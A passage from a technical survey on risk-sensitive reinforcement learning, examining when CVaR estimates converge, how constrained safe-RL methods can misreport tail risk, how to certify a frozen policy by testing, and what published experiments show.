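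### Greedy improvement with shared estimates

All these results for distributions with linear features concern a fixed policy. The CVaR-greedy operator can cycle even with exact tables, but function approximation can also cause cycles in risk-neutral methods.

Young and Sutton (2020) give three small examples in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. An agent chooses once between a left route through states B and D and a right route through states C and E. Nothing is random, and the right route is better by 2 in total. The approximation gives B and E one shared value, and C and D another. The agent evaluates its current route exactly, then switches to whichever of B and C has the higher estimate.

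In all three examples the true value of B is 0 and that of C is 2. Only the values of D and E differ.

| True value of D | True value of E | Choice after evaluating left | Choice after evaluating right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | right | left | alternates forever |
| −1 | −1 | left | right | keeps its first choice |
| −1 | 3 | left | left | always ends on the worse route |

In the first example, an agent on the left route learns that D is worth 1, so C also appears to be worth 1 and looks better than B. After switching to the right route, it learns that E is worth 3. B then appears to be worth 3, and the agent switches back.

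Because the returns are certain, their CVaR equals their mean at every level, so a risk-averse agent that shared values in the same way would make the same mistakes. Checking its estimates against its experience would not reveal these mistakes, because the estimates are exactly right for every state on the current route.

The three examples use an averager, but the guarantee for averagers doesn't cover them because it requires fixed weights. In these examples, the weights depend on which states the agent visits, so they change with the policy. Young and Sutton suggest that keeping the weights fixed throughout training might help, but warn that the policy that collects the data could then limit performance. They also show that the same problems can occur with or without bootstrapping, and with neural networks as well as linear features.

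An agent that avoids accidents is especially prone to this problem. Once it has learned to avoid the ramp, it stops collecting data about it, so its estimate for the ramp depends on updates to other states that share parameters with the ramp. The estimate could drift upwards until the agent tries the ramp again.

Ruszczyński and Yang encountered a related problem when they applied nested risk to an underwater robot that had to visit several points and report its observations. Choosing each action greedily from the fitted values produced a policy that was worse than the previous one in some states. They attribute such failures to the optimisation exploiting errors in the estimates. Instead, they searched over a small family of policies and looked several steps ahead, which made the method more stable. This search finds the best policy if the family contains it and the approximation is perfect;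 otherwise, the resulting policy is heuristic.

### Neural networks

For neural networks the guarantees are much weaker. Ruszczyński and Yang's convergence theorem does not require linear features, but it does require that the model can represent the average of any two functions it can represent. Networks of a fixed size generally cannot do this.

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, cover smooth non-linear functions, including neural networks with smooth activation functions. Their algorithm uses gradient descent, rather than repeated robust updates, to reduce a measure of how far the estimates are from satisfying the fitted robust equation. They proved that, under some assumptions, it converges to a local minimum of this measure. Convergence rules out endless growth or cycling, but the estimates at a local minimum may still be far from the true robust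 values.

Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee also covers neural networks. In episodes of fixed length, their robust agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The rate depends on how complex the errors of the chosen functions can be under the robust update. The algorithm must find the best-fitting functions in the whole class and keep track of every function still consistent with the data. Training a network by gradient descent is not guaranteed to do either.

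Other methods add a neural network to an update that has a proof only in a simpler setting. Yu and Shen support the deep-learning version of their nested update only with numerical experiments. Mandal and colleagues say their theory does not cover their pendulum-control experiment, which uses a neural network.

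## What a safety guarantee built on a tail estimate requires

A designer can try to prevent rare disasters by giving the agent a separate measure of harm, called the cost, and a limit on its tail. The agent then maximises its average reward while keeping

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the limit. Because high costs are bad, the CVaR of a cost averages the largest α share of outcomes. Counting costs as negative rewards turns it into the usual lower-tail CVaR with the opposite sign.

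Most constrained methods limit the average cost instead. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

While it learns, the agent has only an estimate of the CVaR. For that estimate to guarantee that the policy in use meets the limit, four things have to hold:

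- The estimate settles as training continues.
- It settles on the CVaR of the policy that the agent will actually run.
- After a finite amount of training, the learned estimate is close to that value.
- Conditions in use resemble those in training.

A proof that an update is a contraction establishes only that the estimate converges. Nested CVaR and the risk-level decomposition both converge, but either can converge to a value other than the static CVaR of the resulting policy.

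### A number that belongs to another plan

At the ramp, the CVaR-greedy estimates end up alternating. In odd rounds, the estimate for continuing is −9.5. This is the CVaR of continuing once and then stopping, which tips the robot over in 5% of episodes. But a robot that acts on this estimate continues every time, so it is certain to tip over eventually, and its true CVaR is −10.33.

Suppose the designer requires a CVaR of at least −10, the value of stopping at once. The robot would pass this check and then violate the limit in an odd round, but would stop at once and meet it in an even round. Averaging the two alternating estimates for continuing would not help, because their average, −9.89, also passes.

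The designer can catch the error by freezing the policy and re-evaluating it. The return-distribution operator for a fixed policy is a contraction, so the estimate for always continuing would converge to −10.33.

Because of discounting, the CVaR differs by less than 1 between the two plans, although the probability of an accident rises from 5% to 100%. A robot that tips over on its sixth crossing still has a return of about 1.1, because it has already collected reward and the discount has shrunk the penalty. A limit on the CVaR of a discounted return therefore does not limit the probability of an accident. If accidents are equally bad whenever they happen, the designer can instead assign each one an undiscounted cost of 1. The CVaR of this cost at α = 0.1 is 0.5 for continuing once and 1 for always continuing.

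Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, omit discounting for this reason when they limit the probability of failure. Tetteh and Fleming point out a related mismatch in deep-learning methods, which usually train on discounted costs but are evaluated on the total undiscounted cost of whole episodes.

### Following the gradient of the CVaR

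A policy-gradient method runs complete episodes and directly adjusts the policy's parameters to make bad episodes less likely. Because it uses the actual total of each episode, it doesn't need bootstrapping or a greedy choice between estimated distributions, the combination that caused the cycle at the ramp.

For the CVaR of a cost, *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* gives the gradient as the average, over episodes in the tail, of

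(C − q) ∇log P,

where q is the cost at the edge of the tail and ∇log P is the direction in parameter space that makes the episode more likely. The agent moves the opposite way. It does not need to know the transition probabilities, because they do not depend on its parameters.

Chow and colleagues (in work separate from the risk-level decomposition of Chow, Tamar and colleagues) extended this approach to CVaR limits. For costs, the maximum formula becomes a minimum over thresholds ν:

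CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α }.

The method adds to the agent's objective a penalty equal to a weight λ times the amount by which the expression in braces exceeds the limit. After each batch of episodes, it updates the threshold, the policy and the weight. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The threshold moves fastest and the weight slowest, so in the proof the slower quantities count as constant in the analysis of the faster ones.

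They proved that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed maximum episode length under every policy, and standard step sizes. It also assumes that at least one policy meets the limit with some margin and that action probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. A neural network with smooth activation functions can satisfy the smoothness condition, so the policy doesn't have to be a table of action probabilities.

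A local optimum can still be a poor policy. In another constructed example, the robot at the ramp continues with probability q on each visit, regardless of its earlier crossings. It adjusts q by following the exact gradient of its CVaR. The table shows how the CVaR depends on q.

| Probability of continuing, q | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −10.5 |
| 0.947 | −10.95 |
| 0.98 | −10.61 |
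| 1 | −10.33 |

If q starts below 0.947, the robot learns to stop at once, but if it starts above, the robot learns to continue every time and an accident becomes certain. At lower values of q, the tail contains only accidents and immediate stops, which return −10, so continuing more often only adds accidents. When q is close to 1, the robot seldom stops at once, and continuing more often replaces the remaining returns of −10 in the tail with better ones.

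Chow and colleagues' gradient method converges from both starting points, but not to the best plan, because its policies leave out the running total.

Policy gradients also need many episodes, because only those in the tail contribute to the gradient of the CVaR. For a purchasing problem with at most 20 steps, Chow and colleagues sampled 500,000 episodes. In one method that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the penalty weight depends on the CVaR of the ten most recent training episodes at α = 0.1. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so one lucky or unlucky run can change the weight considerably.

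### Replacing complete episodes with a critic

An actor-critic method reduces this noise by learning values (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and using them to guide the policy's updates. In Chow and colleagues' version, the actor and critic both use a state that includes the running threshold, so the critic only has to learn an ordinary expectation. They proved that a critic with linear features converges for a fixed policy.

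The convergence theorem for the policy also requires the critic's residual, the largest gap between its estimates and their exact Bellman updates, to shrink to zero. Linear features usually leave some residual however long the agent trains, and the theorem then does not apply. A residual of ε allows an error of up to ε/(1 − γ) in the values, or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

The theorem also assumes that the agent samples later states less often, in proportion to the discount. An agent that simply runs its policy does not, and Chow and colleagues knew of no rigorous convergence proof for that case.

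Deep-learning methods depart further from the theory. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC). WCSAC's safety critic estimates the distribution of future cost for each state and action. The algorithm calculates a CVaR from this distribution and raises the penalty weight if the CVaR exceeds the limit. The paper lists a safety criterion, the algorithm, two kinds of critic and experiments as its contributions, but no convergence theorem.

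One of the two critics assumes that the cost has a normal distribution, so at α = 0.1 its CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so this critic's estimate would be about 63 instead of 100. If the limit were 80, the policy would pass despite violating it. Yang and colleagues warn that the normal approximation can underestimate costs, and they found that their other critic, which learns quantiles, was more cautious.

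Even with a perfect critic, an algorithm can get the wrong number if it combines the critic's estimates incorrectly. According to *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024), WCSAC averages the CVaRs of individual states, which gives a lower figure than the CVaR of the whole episode. They suggest that this is why WCSAC exceeded the cost limits in their experiments.

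Suppose, for example, that the starting state determines the cost, which is 100 from a tenth of starting states and 0 from the others. Each state's CVaR equals its certain cost, so the average of the CVaRs is 10, which is just the mean cost and doesn't reflect the tail. The CVaR of a randomly chosen episode, however, is 100.

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also average CVaRs over starting states and call this the more conservative choice. They compare it with the CVaR of a cost averaged over all starting states. But a real episode has only one starting state, and the averaged CVaR underestimates the CVaR of real episodes' costs or, at best, equals it.

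A critic that underestimates risk can also delay its own correction. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) note in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that WCSAC sets its penalty weight from the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent violates the limit. Their method instead sets the weight from the CVaR of costs in completed episodes, although the actor still relies on the critic to choose actions.

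### Guarantees beyond a local optimum

Kim and colleagues proved convergence to an optimal policy that meets the constraints, which they describe as the first such result for constraints of this kind. The result covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the spectral risk measure that weights the worst α share of outcomes equally and ignores the rest.

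Fixing a threshold turns the CVaR constraint into a limit on an expectation, and their method improves a separate policy for each threshold. If a policy breaks a limit, the method updates it mainly to reduce the cost. At the same time, the method shifts a probability distribution over thresholds towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limits.

The proof needs a table with an entry for each combination of state, accumulated cost and elapsed discount γᵗ, so the number of combinations must be finite. An endless discounted problem has infinitely many values of γᵗ, so a programmer would have to round them or cut episodes short. The proof also uses a finite set of thresholds and exact values instead of samples. If the set omits the ideal threshold, the reward may be lower, but an unsafe policy still cannot be admitted, because the expression in the minimum formula is never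 below the CVaR at any threshold.

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used neural networks and removed the accumulated cost from the state for a fair comparison with other methods. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the policies they tested.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise a spectral risk measure without constraints. They keep the accumulated reward in the state and alternate between finding the best policy for the current threshold (or set of thresholds, for spectral measures other than CVaR) and resetting the threshold to match that policy's return distribution. They prove that the objective never decreases between rounds and is always a lower bound on the best achievable value.

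This guarantee still allows a suboptimal policy. When applied to CVaR at the ramp, the alternation can stay at any of the three starting thresholds where the score peaks, although only −7 gives the best plan. At each peak, the threshold equals the quantile of the return from the plan it produces, so the reported CVaR is correct for the plan the robot follows, provided the robot keeps updating its threshold.

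### Safety during training

None of these theorems bounds the number of unsafe episodes during learning, because they describe only what happens after infinitely many updates or how far an exact calculation is from its limit. Zhang and Weng distinguish safe execution, which concerns the finished policy, from safe learning, which concerns every policy used along the way. They say that methods with an adjustable penalty weight, such as Chow and colleagues' method, do not guarantee safety during learning. The weight rises in response to violations, so it can rise too late to prevent them.

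Zhang and Weng instead use a barrier, which adds

ln(d − estimated risk)/η

to the objective, where η sets the strength of the barrier. This term falls towards minus infinity as the estimated risk approaches the limit, so the agent has a strong reason to stay below it. The logarithm is undefined once the estimate exceeds the limit, so the first policy already has to be safe. The barrier also acts only on the estimated risk. If the estimate is 30 too low, a policy can exceed the limit by almost 30 without reaching the barrier.

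Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot strictly satisfy a safety constraint while it explores, because it has to try actions before it can learn their costs.

### Errors on the safe side

An estimate of a policy's risk can be inaccurate and still show that the policy meets a limit, as long as the estimate is certain not to be too low. The table sorts the main errors by whether they make the estimate too high or too low.

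| Source of the error | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| Grid of returns that stops short of the worst outcomes | too low |
| Too few quantiles to represent rare disasters | too low |
| Choosing actions inside the risk-level decomposition | too low or exact |
| Averaging CVaRs over starting states | too low or exact |
| Coarse grid that covers all possible returns | too high or exact |
| Rounding the running threshold up | too high or exact |
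| Fixed threshold in the CVaR formula | too high or exact |
| Nested CVaR read as static CVaR | either |
| Normal approximation of the cost | either |
| Parameters shared between states | either |

The normal approximation appears under "either" because it overestimates some tails. If a policy costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, but the approximation gives about 185.

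If the estimated tail cost is too low, the designer may approve an unsafe policy. Overestimating the cost leaves the guarantee intact but can make the agent useless. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) observed the second problem with WCSAC in a maze. A short path to the goal carried a small risk of a very high cost, while a longer path had a fixed cost within the limit. When the very high cost was rare enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the longer path's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate.

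Their remedy is to choose exploratory actions using the low end of several critics' cost estimates. The agent then tries actions whose cost is uncertain and can discover that they are safe. If the low estimates are too low, however, the agent incurs the extra cost during training.

### Testing a frozen policy

A designer who can test a policy before using it does not need training to converge. The designer can freeze the policy, run it for new episodes and record the total cost of each. If the episodes are independent, these totals are a random sample from the distribution whose CVaR matters, whether or not the training estimates converged.

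Such a test would quickly show that the estimate at the ramp is false. The robot that always continues has an accident in every episode, whereas under the plan that the estimate of −9.5 describes, three accidents in three episodes would have a probability of 1 in 8,000. The tester would have to run each episode to its end, because about 60% would show no accident if cut off after ten crossings.

Training records are no substitute for testing the final policy. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, the logged return was 2,715 about two-thirds of the way through training, but the final policy, which no longer chose actions at random, had a return of −628.

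A policy that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p, it completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is about 5%, so 1,000 episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or roughly 3/n in general. But a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes would go unseen in 1,000 episodes about 90% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

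To turn this into a bound on CVaR, the tester needs to know the highest cost B that an episode can have. The tester also chooses a threshold ν before the test. If the true probability of a cost above ν is at most p, then the expected excess over ν is at most p(B − ν), and the minimum formula gives

CVaR_α(C) ≤ ν + p(B − ν)/α.

The table shows the resulting bounds at 95% confidence when no test episode has a cost above ν. The third column gives the amount the tester has to add to ν, as a share of B − ν.

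| Test episodes | Bound on p | Amount added at α = 0.05 | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 59% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6.0% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.60% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.060% | less than 0.01% |

Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes for each policy and called a policy tail-safe if the ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of at most 25. In their speed-control tasks, each step over the speed limit costs 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so B = 1,000. A policy that speeds at every step in one episode out of 400, and never in the others, has a CVaR of exactly 25 at α = 0.1, yet it has a 78% chance of completing 100 episodes without any cost. After 100 cost-free episodes, the bound above is still 295. Certifying a limit of 25 without further assumptions would take 1,197 cost-free episodes. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge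 that each of their main CVaR estimates depends on only ten tail episodes.

If some test episodes are costly, a more general bound applies. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample's distribution can lie from the true one. With 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding any given cost is at most the observed share plus

ε = √(ln 20 / (2n)).

In the worst case, a further share ε of episodes all cost B, so the tester fills ε of the tail with B and the remaining α − ε with the most costly test episodes. With 1,000 episodes, ε is 0.039, so the tester assigns the highest possible cost to 77% of a 5% tail. With 100,000 episodes, the figure is still 7.7%. The bound is very cautious because it holds for any distribution of costs up to B. If costs have no upper limit, no number of episodes can bound the CVaR without further assumptions, because an unseen outcome could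 be arbitrarily costly.

The tester must also choose the policy before seeing the test results, or correct for choosing it afterward. Suppose someone tests 20 versions of a policy for 1,000 episodes each and keeps one that has no failures. For the bound on the failure rate to hold with 95% confidence whichever version is chosen, each test needs 99.75% confidence, which doubles the bound to 0.6%. To avoid this correction, the tester can choose a version first and then test it on new episodes.

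A certificate applies only to the conditions of the test. If the designer can show that no kind of episode is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, then the CVaR in use at level α is at most the tested CVaR at level α/k. CVaR at level α is the worst average that can result from making outcomes up to 1/α times as likely, and the change in conditions multiplies that limit by k. For k = 2, a tester who wants a guarantee at α = 0.05 should certify the policy at 0.025. No such k exists if the policy can encounter situations in use that could not have arisen in testing.

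## What experiments show

The counterexamples in the earlier sections have few enough states that we can calculate exactly where their estimates end up. Training an agent adds sampling noise, exploration and usually a neural network, which could hide these failures or create new ones. Experiments by Lim and Malik, and by Zhou and colleagues, found that trained agents using the CVaR-greedy update had worse tail outcomes than agents that took the past into account. By contrast, when Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) replaced the greedy update in a team of game-playing agents with Lim and Malik's update in *RiskQ*, the team did badly.

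| Study | Task | Risk measure | Training runs | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Malik | option trading | CVaR at several levels | 3 per stock and level | 1,000 simulated and 10 real price histories per policy |
| Lim and Malik | the Atari game Asterix | CVaR at 0.25 | 3 | 100 new games per run |
| Zhou and colleagues | small grid | CVaR, level not stated | not stated | returns of episodes |
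| Muni and colleagues | grid with craters | CVaR from 0.01 to 1 | 10 | 10,000 new episodes per policy |
| Shen and colleagues | team games | mostly a milder measure | at least 5 | win rates and average returns |

### A task with a known answer

Lim and Malik began with a task of three decisions, each between a steady reward and a risky one. Both rewards are normally distributed. The steady one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the risky one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.9, they trained agents at levels between about 0.5 and 0.9. Their method achieved a higher CVaR than the CVaR-greedy agent at every level they tested.

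The total return is also normally distributed, so one can calculate what the CVaR-greedy rule would choose with perfect estimates. The table compares that choice with the best fixed plan, where a fixed plan is one that ignores the rewards received along the way.

| Level α | CVaR of the best fixed plan | CVaR of the CVaR-greedy plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.93 | 1.86 |
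| 0.75 | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

If the last decision is judged on its own, the steady reward is better at levels below about 0.81. Over three decisions, good and bad luck partly cancel, so taking the risky reward every time is the best fixed plan at levels above about 0.65. Lim and Malik put these two switching points at about 0.83 and 0.625. Between 0.65 and 0.81, the CVaR-greedy agent is too cautious because it judges later decisions without counting the risks it has already taken.

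The loss never exceeds about 0.15, and it disappears at the cautious levels that matter most for safety. At α = 0.1, for example, both plans take the steady reward three times. Any advantage that Lim and Malik measured below α = 0.65 must therefore have another cause. Their agent may have gained by responding to the rewards it had already received, or the CVaR-greedy agent may have learned its distributions less accurately.

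### Option trading and Asterix

In the trading task, the agent holds an option to sell a share at a fixed price on any of the next 100 days. When it uses the option, it earns the difference between the fixed price and the lower market price. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to data from ten large US companies for 2005 to 2015, trained the agents on simulated prices, and tested them on both simulated prices and real ones from 2016 to 2019. In both tests, agents trained with their method had a higher CVaR than the CVaR-greedy and risk-neutral agents, and the gaps were largest at low CVaR levels.

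The agent receives nothing until it sells, so its running total stays at zero until then. With γ = 0.999, the threshold in Lim and Malik's method rises by only about 10% over the 100 days, so their agent pursues nearly the same target throughout, while the CVaR-greedy agent recalculates the tail every day. The task therefore separates CVaR's time inconsistency from the problem of tracking rewards.

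The task provides less evidence about disasters, because the option never pays less than zero, so the worst outcome is a missed profit. The real-price test is also small. At α = 0.2, a policy's CVaR on one stock is the average of its two worst episodes out of ten. For normally distributed returns, this estimate is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.40 below. Averaging over policies and stocks reduces the noise but not this bias. All three methods were tested the same way, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

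Lim and Malik trained each agent on Asterix for 30 million steps at α = 0.25. Their method produced more concentrated returns and, overall, a better CVaR than the risk-neutral and CVaR-greedy agents. The CVaR-greedy agent was trained to avoid bad outcomes, but it did worse than the risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change the ranking. The scores also mostly describe the opening of each game, because γ was 0.99 and a reward 459 steps into the game counts for only 1% of its value.

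### Longer training, worse route

Zhou and colleagues built a small grid that the agent crosses from one corner to the other. Each step gives a reward of −2. Yellow cells give 100 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, blue cells always give 20, and orange cells give −100. The researchers compared their history-based method with Lim and Malik's method and with an implicit quantile network (IQN) that uses the CVaR-greedy update.

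IQN settled on a route through blue cells. Lim and Malik's method found a slightly better route, and the history-based method found the best of the three. Zhou and colleagues also list each agent's moves at three points in training. After 100,000 steps, IQN was following the same route that Lim and Malik's method later settled on. By 200,000 steps, IQN had switched to its final, worse route, so the extra training had lowered the CVaR that IQN was supposed to maximise.

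A simplified version shows why. Suppose the agent chooses three times between a yellow and a blue cell, with α = 0.1 and no step costs or discounting. A single yellow cell has a CVaR of 0 because the worst tenth of its outcomes are all failures. The CVaR-greedy agent therefore takes the blue cell each time and collects 60. If it took the yellow cell each time, all three would fail in only 1.6% of episodes, and the total would have a CVaR of 84.4.

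An agent that also observes its rewards can do better still. It chooses yellow cells until one gives a reward, then chooses blue cells for the rest of the episode, which achieves a CVaR of 91.9. The history-based method could not learn this plan because its histories omit rewards, so the best of the three methods is not necessarily the best possible.

Zhou and colleagues report that IQN's return on the grid was always negative, which is inconsistent with the rest of their account. Six steps subtract only 12 from the return and a single blue cell adds 20. The return could be negative only if the route also crossed an orange cell, which they do not mention.

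Their second test modifies Mountain-Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added a penalty, scaled by a parameter c, that depends on how hard the car accelerates. With no acceleration, it is 2c with probability 0.25, and at full power it is always c. The baseline was IQTD3, a distributional actor-critic without memory. The history-based method clearly outperformed it when c was 0.5 or more, and the difference was smaller when c was 0.25 or less.

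The history-based agent in this comparison has both a different update and a memory, in the form of a recurrent network that reads the last ten steps. One of the four objectives Zhou and colleagues tested was the mean, for which the greedy update is sound, so any gain on that objective would have to come from something other than fixing the treatment of risk. Testing an IQTD3 agent with the same memory would have separated the effect of the update from that of the memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks are simple.

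None of these results shows a trained agent cycling forever. In the grid, IQN moved steadily towards a poor route and stayed there, which matches the wrong answers that the CVaR-greedy update reaches in short episodes. A tabular version of IQN also settled on the sure loss in the second state of Zhou and colleagues' three-state problem, which agrees with the exact calculation.

### Comparing estimates with new episodes

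Running a finished policy measures its risk but doesn't show whether the agent estimated that risk correctly. Muni and colleagues checked both on a 20-cell grid where a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding craters, and a quarter of its moves go in an unintended direction. Each step carries a penalty of 1, or 10 in a crater, with γ = 0.9. They solved the problem with value iteration, which uses the transition probabilities, and with Q-learning, which does not. Both methods store the running total.

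At low levels, both methods had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy in 10,000 new episodes. They agreed closely except between levels 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. There, Q-learning differed slightly and varied more between runs. When two routes have nearly equal scores, noise in learning can easily lead to the worse one, but choosing it lowers the score only slightly.

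The new episodes matter because the theoretical guarantee is weak at the more cautious levels, where α is small. Muni and colleagues divided the running total into 5,000 intervals, each 0.044 wide, and their bound puts the resulting error in the CVaR at no more than 0.396/α. That limit is 0.4 for the mean (α = 1), but 7.9 at α = 0.05 and 39.6 at α = 0.01, on returns that range from −100 to 0. Their experiments also showed the upper and lower estimates moving closer together as the intervals were narrowed.

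Two details limit what the test shows about safety. Muni and colleagues report that cautious policies entered craters less often, but they gave later entries less weight. An entry after 20 steps counts as only 0.12 of an entry, so a policy could improve this figure by entering craters later. The robot was also far from cautious while learning, and was probably still moving mostly at random when training ended. They set exploration to fall from fully random to 10% random over 100 million steps. Completing that schedule within their 75,000 training episodes would require over 1,300 steps per episode, which is unlikely on such a small grid.

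The experiment compares the new method only with a risk-neutral policy, so it does not show how much worse the CVaR-greedy update would have done on the same grid. Moghimi and Ku, whose agent also tracks its accumulated reward, do report better results than both risk-neutral agents and earlier risk-sensitive ones.

Neural networks can also produce quantile estimates that no distribution could have. Shen and colleagues point out that a quantile network's estimate of the 20% quantile can exceed its estimate of the median. An average over the levels below α would then no longer describe the lowest outcomes. The researchers tried several remedies and chose to sort the estimated quantiles, which performed well in their games, although the sorted values can still be wrong.

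In Kim and colleagues' constrained learning experiments, WCSAC exceeded its cost limits. These breaches suggest a gap between predicted and actual costs, but a penalty that reacted too slowly could also explain them. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by freezing the policy and comparing the critic's predicted CVaR with the CVaR of new episodes.

### The contrary result from team games

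RiskQ trains several agents that share one reward but act separately. Each agent learns a distribution for its own part of the outcome, and each quantile of the team's return is a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles. Shen and colleagues proved that if every agent picks its best action under the same risk measure, the team's joint action is also best under that measure. The theorem covers VaR and measures that average quantiles with fixed weights, including CVaR.

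RiskQ uses the same kind of greedy update as IQN, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this update is not a contraction. When they replaced it with Lim and Malik's method, the modified version performed poorly. They concluded that fixing the problem "may not be important enough for performance improvement", since existing methods already work well.

The result is good evidence that an agent can play well without a convergence guarantee, but much weaker evidence about tail risk, because most of the experiments measure wins or average returns. Their default risk measure, the Wang measure, is also mild. It shifts weight towards bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. At their setting of 0.75, the worst 5% of outcomes receive about 19% of the weight, whereas CVaR at α = 0.05 gives them all of it. For normally distributed returns, this setting is about as cautious as CVaR at α = 0.53.

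In several experiments, the team of agents fights the built-in opponent of the strategy game StarCraft II. Shen and colleagues suggest that cautious agents do well there because they stay alive longer, which helps them eliminate their opponents. If they are right, a higher win rate is not evidence that the worst defeats became less severe. They note that in earlier tests on six Atari games, risk-seeking agents did better in three.

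The replacement may also have failed for reasons unrelated to convergence. Lim and Malik's method subtracts each reward from a threshold measured in units of the agent's return. In RiskQ, the reward belongs to the whole team, while each agent's distribution describes only its own part, so subtracting the full reward from every agent's threshold would count it several times. Shen and colleagues say that they replaced IQN with Lim and Malik's method but don't explain how they handled the thresholds.

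Even when rewards are divided correctly, giving each agent its own threshold can break the team's coordination. Suppose the team needs a total of 12 and one agent is certain to contribute 10. The other can contribute a certain 2 or toss a coin for 0 or 20. The certain 2 meets the target, while the coin toss leaves the team 2 short half the time. But if each agent's threshold is half the target, or 6, the second agent's shortfall is 4 with the certain option and 3 on average with the coin toss, so it tosses the coin.

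Shen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that losing coordination hurts performance, which fell in most games when they made about half of the agents use a different risk measure from the rest. A fairer test of the update would use a single agent, or a version of Lim and Malik's rule adapted to teams, and compare the CVaR of new episodes.

One test of RiskQ recorded crashes as well as returns. Two agents drive cars towards a goal, one following the other, and can crash if they exceed a speed limit. In the first version, speeding always causes a crash, and RiskQ maximised CVaR at 0.2. In the second, the probability of a crash depends on the excess speed, and RiskQ maximised the mean. RiskQ had higher returns and fewer crashes than the other methods in both versions. Risk aversion alone cannot explain its low crash count, because it also crashed less when it maximised the mean, which ignores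 risk.

### Language models

None of these agents is a language model. Whether a language model could fail in the same ways depends on how its training method uses scores. Some methods give each complete response a single score and put extra weight on the worst-scoring share. Like policy gradients, they estimate the tail from finished responses, so they do not use the CVaR-greedy recursion and cannot develop its cycles. If they also train a critic to reduce noise, an inaccurate critic can still bias the updates. A method that learned a distribution of future scores for each partial response, and used the CVaR of that distribution to choose the next word, would be subject to the same failures.

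Randomness is also different for language models, because adding a chosen word to a text has only one possible result. If a given response also always gets the same score, a model that gave the best-scoring response to every prompt would have the highest mean and the highest CVaR at every level. Risk aversion matters when the model cannot do this, for instance because training that improves its answers to some prompts worsens its answers to others.

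Suppose a tenth of prompts are provocative. One version of a model scores 10 on ordinary prompts and −20 on provocative ones, while another scores 7 and 0. Their means are 7 and 6.3, but their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are −20 and 0. Training on the worst tenth of all responses favours the second version. If the trainer instead takes the worst tenth of responses to each prompt separately and averages the results, the scores are 7 and 6.3 again, and training favours the first version. This is the same error as averaging CVaRs over starting states. Both calculations depend on the scoring rule, since a harmful response that receives a high score is never counted in the worst tenth.
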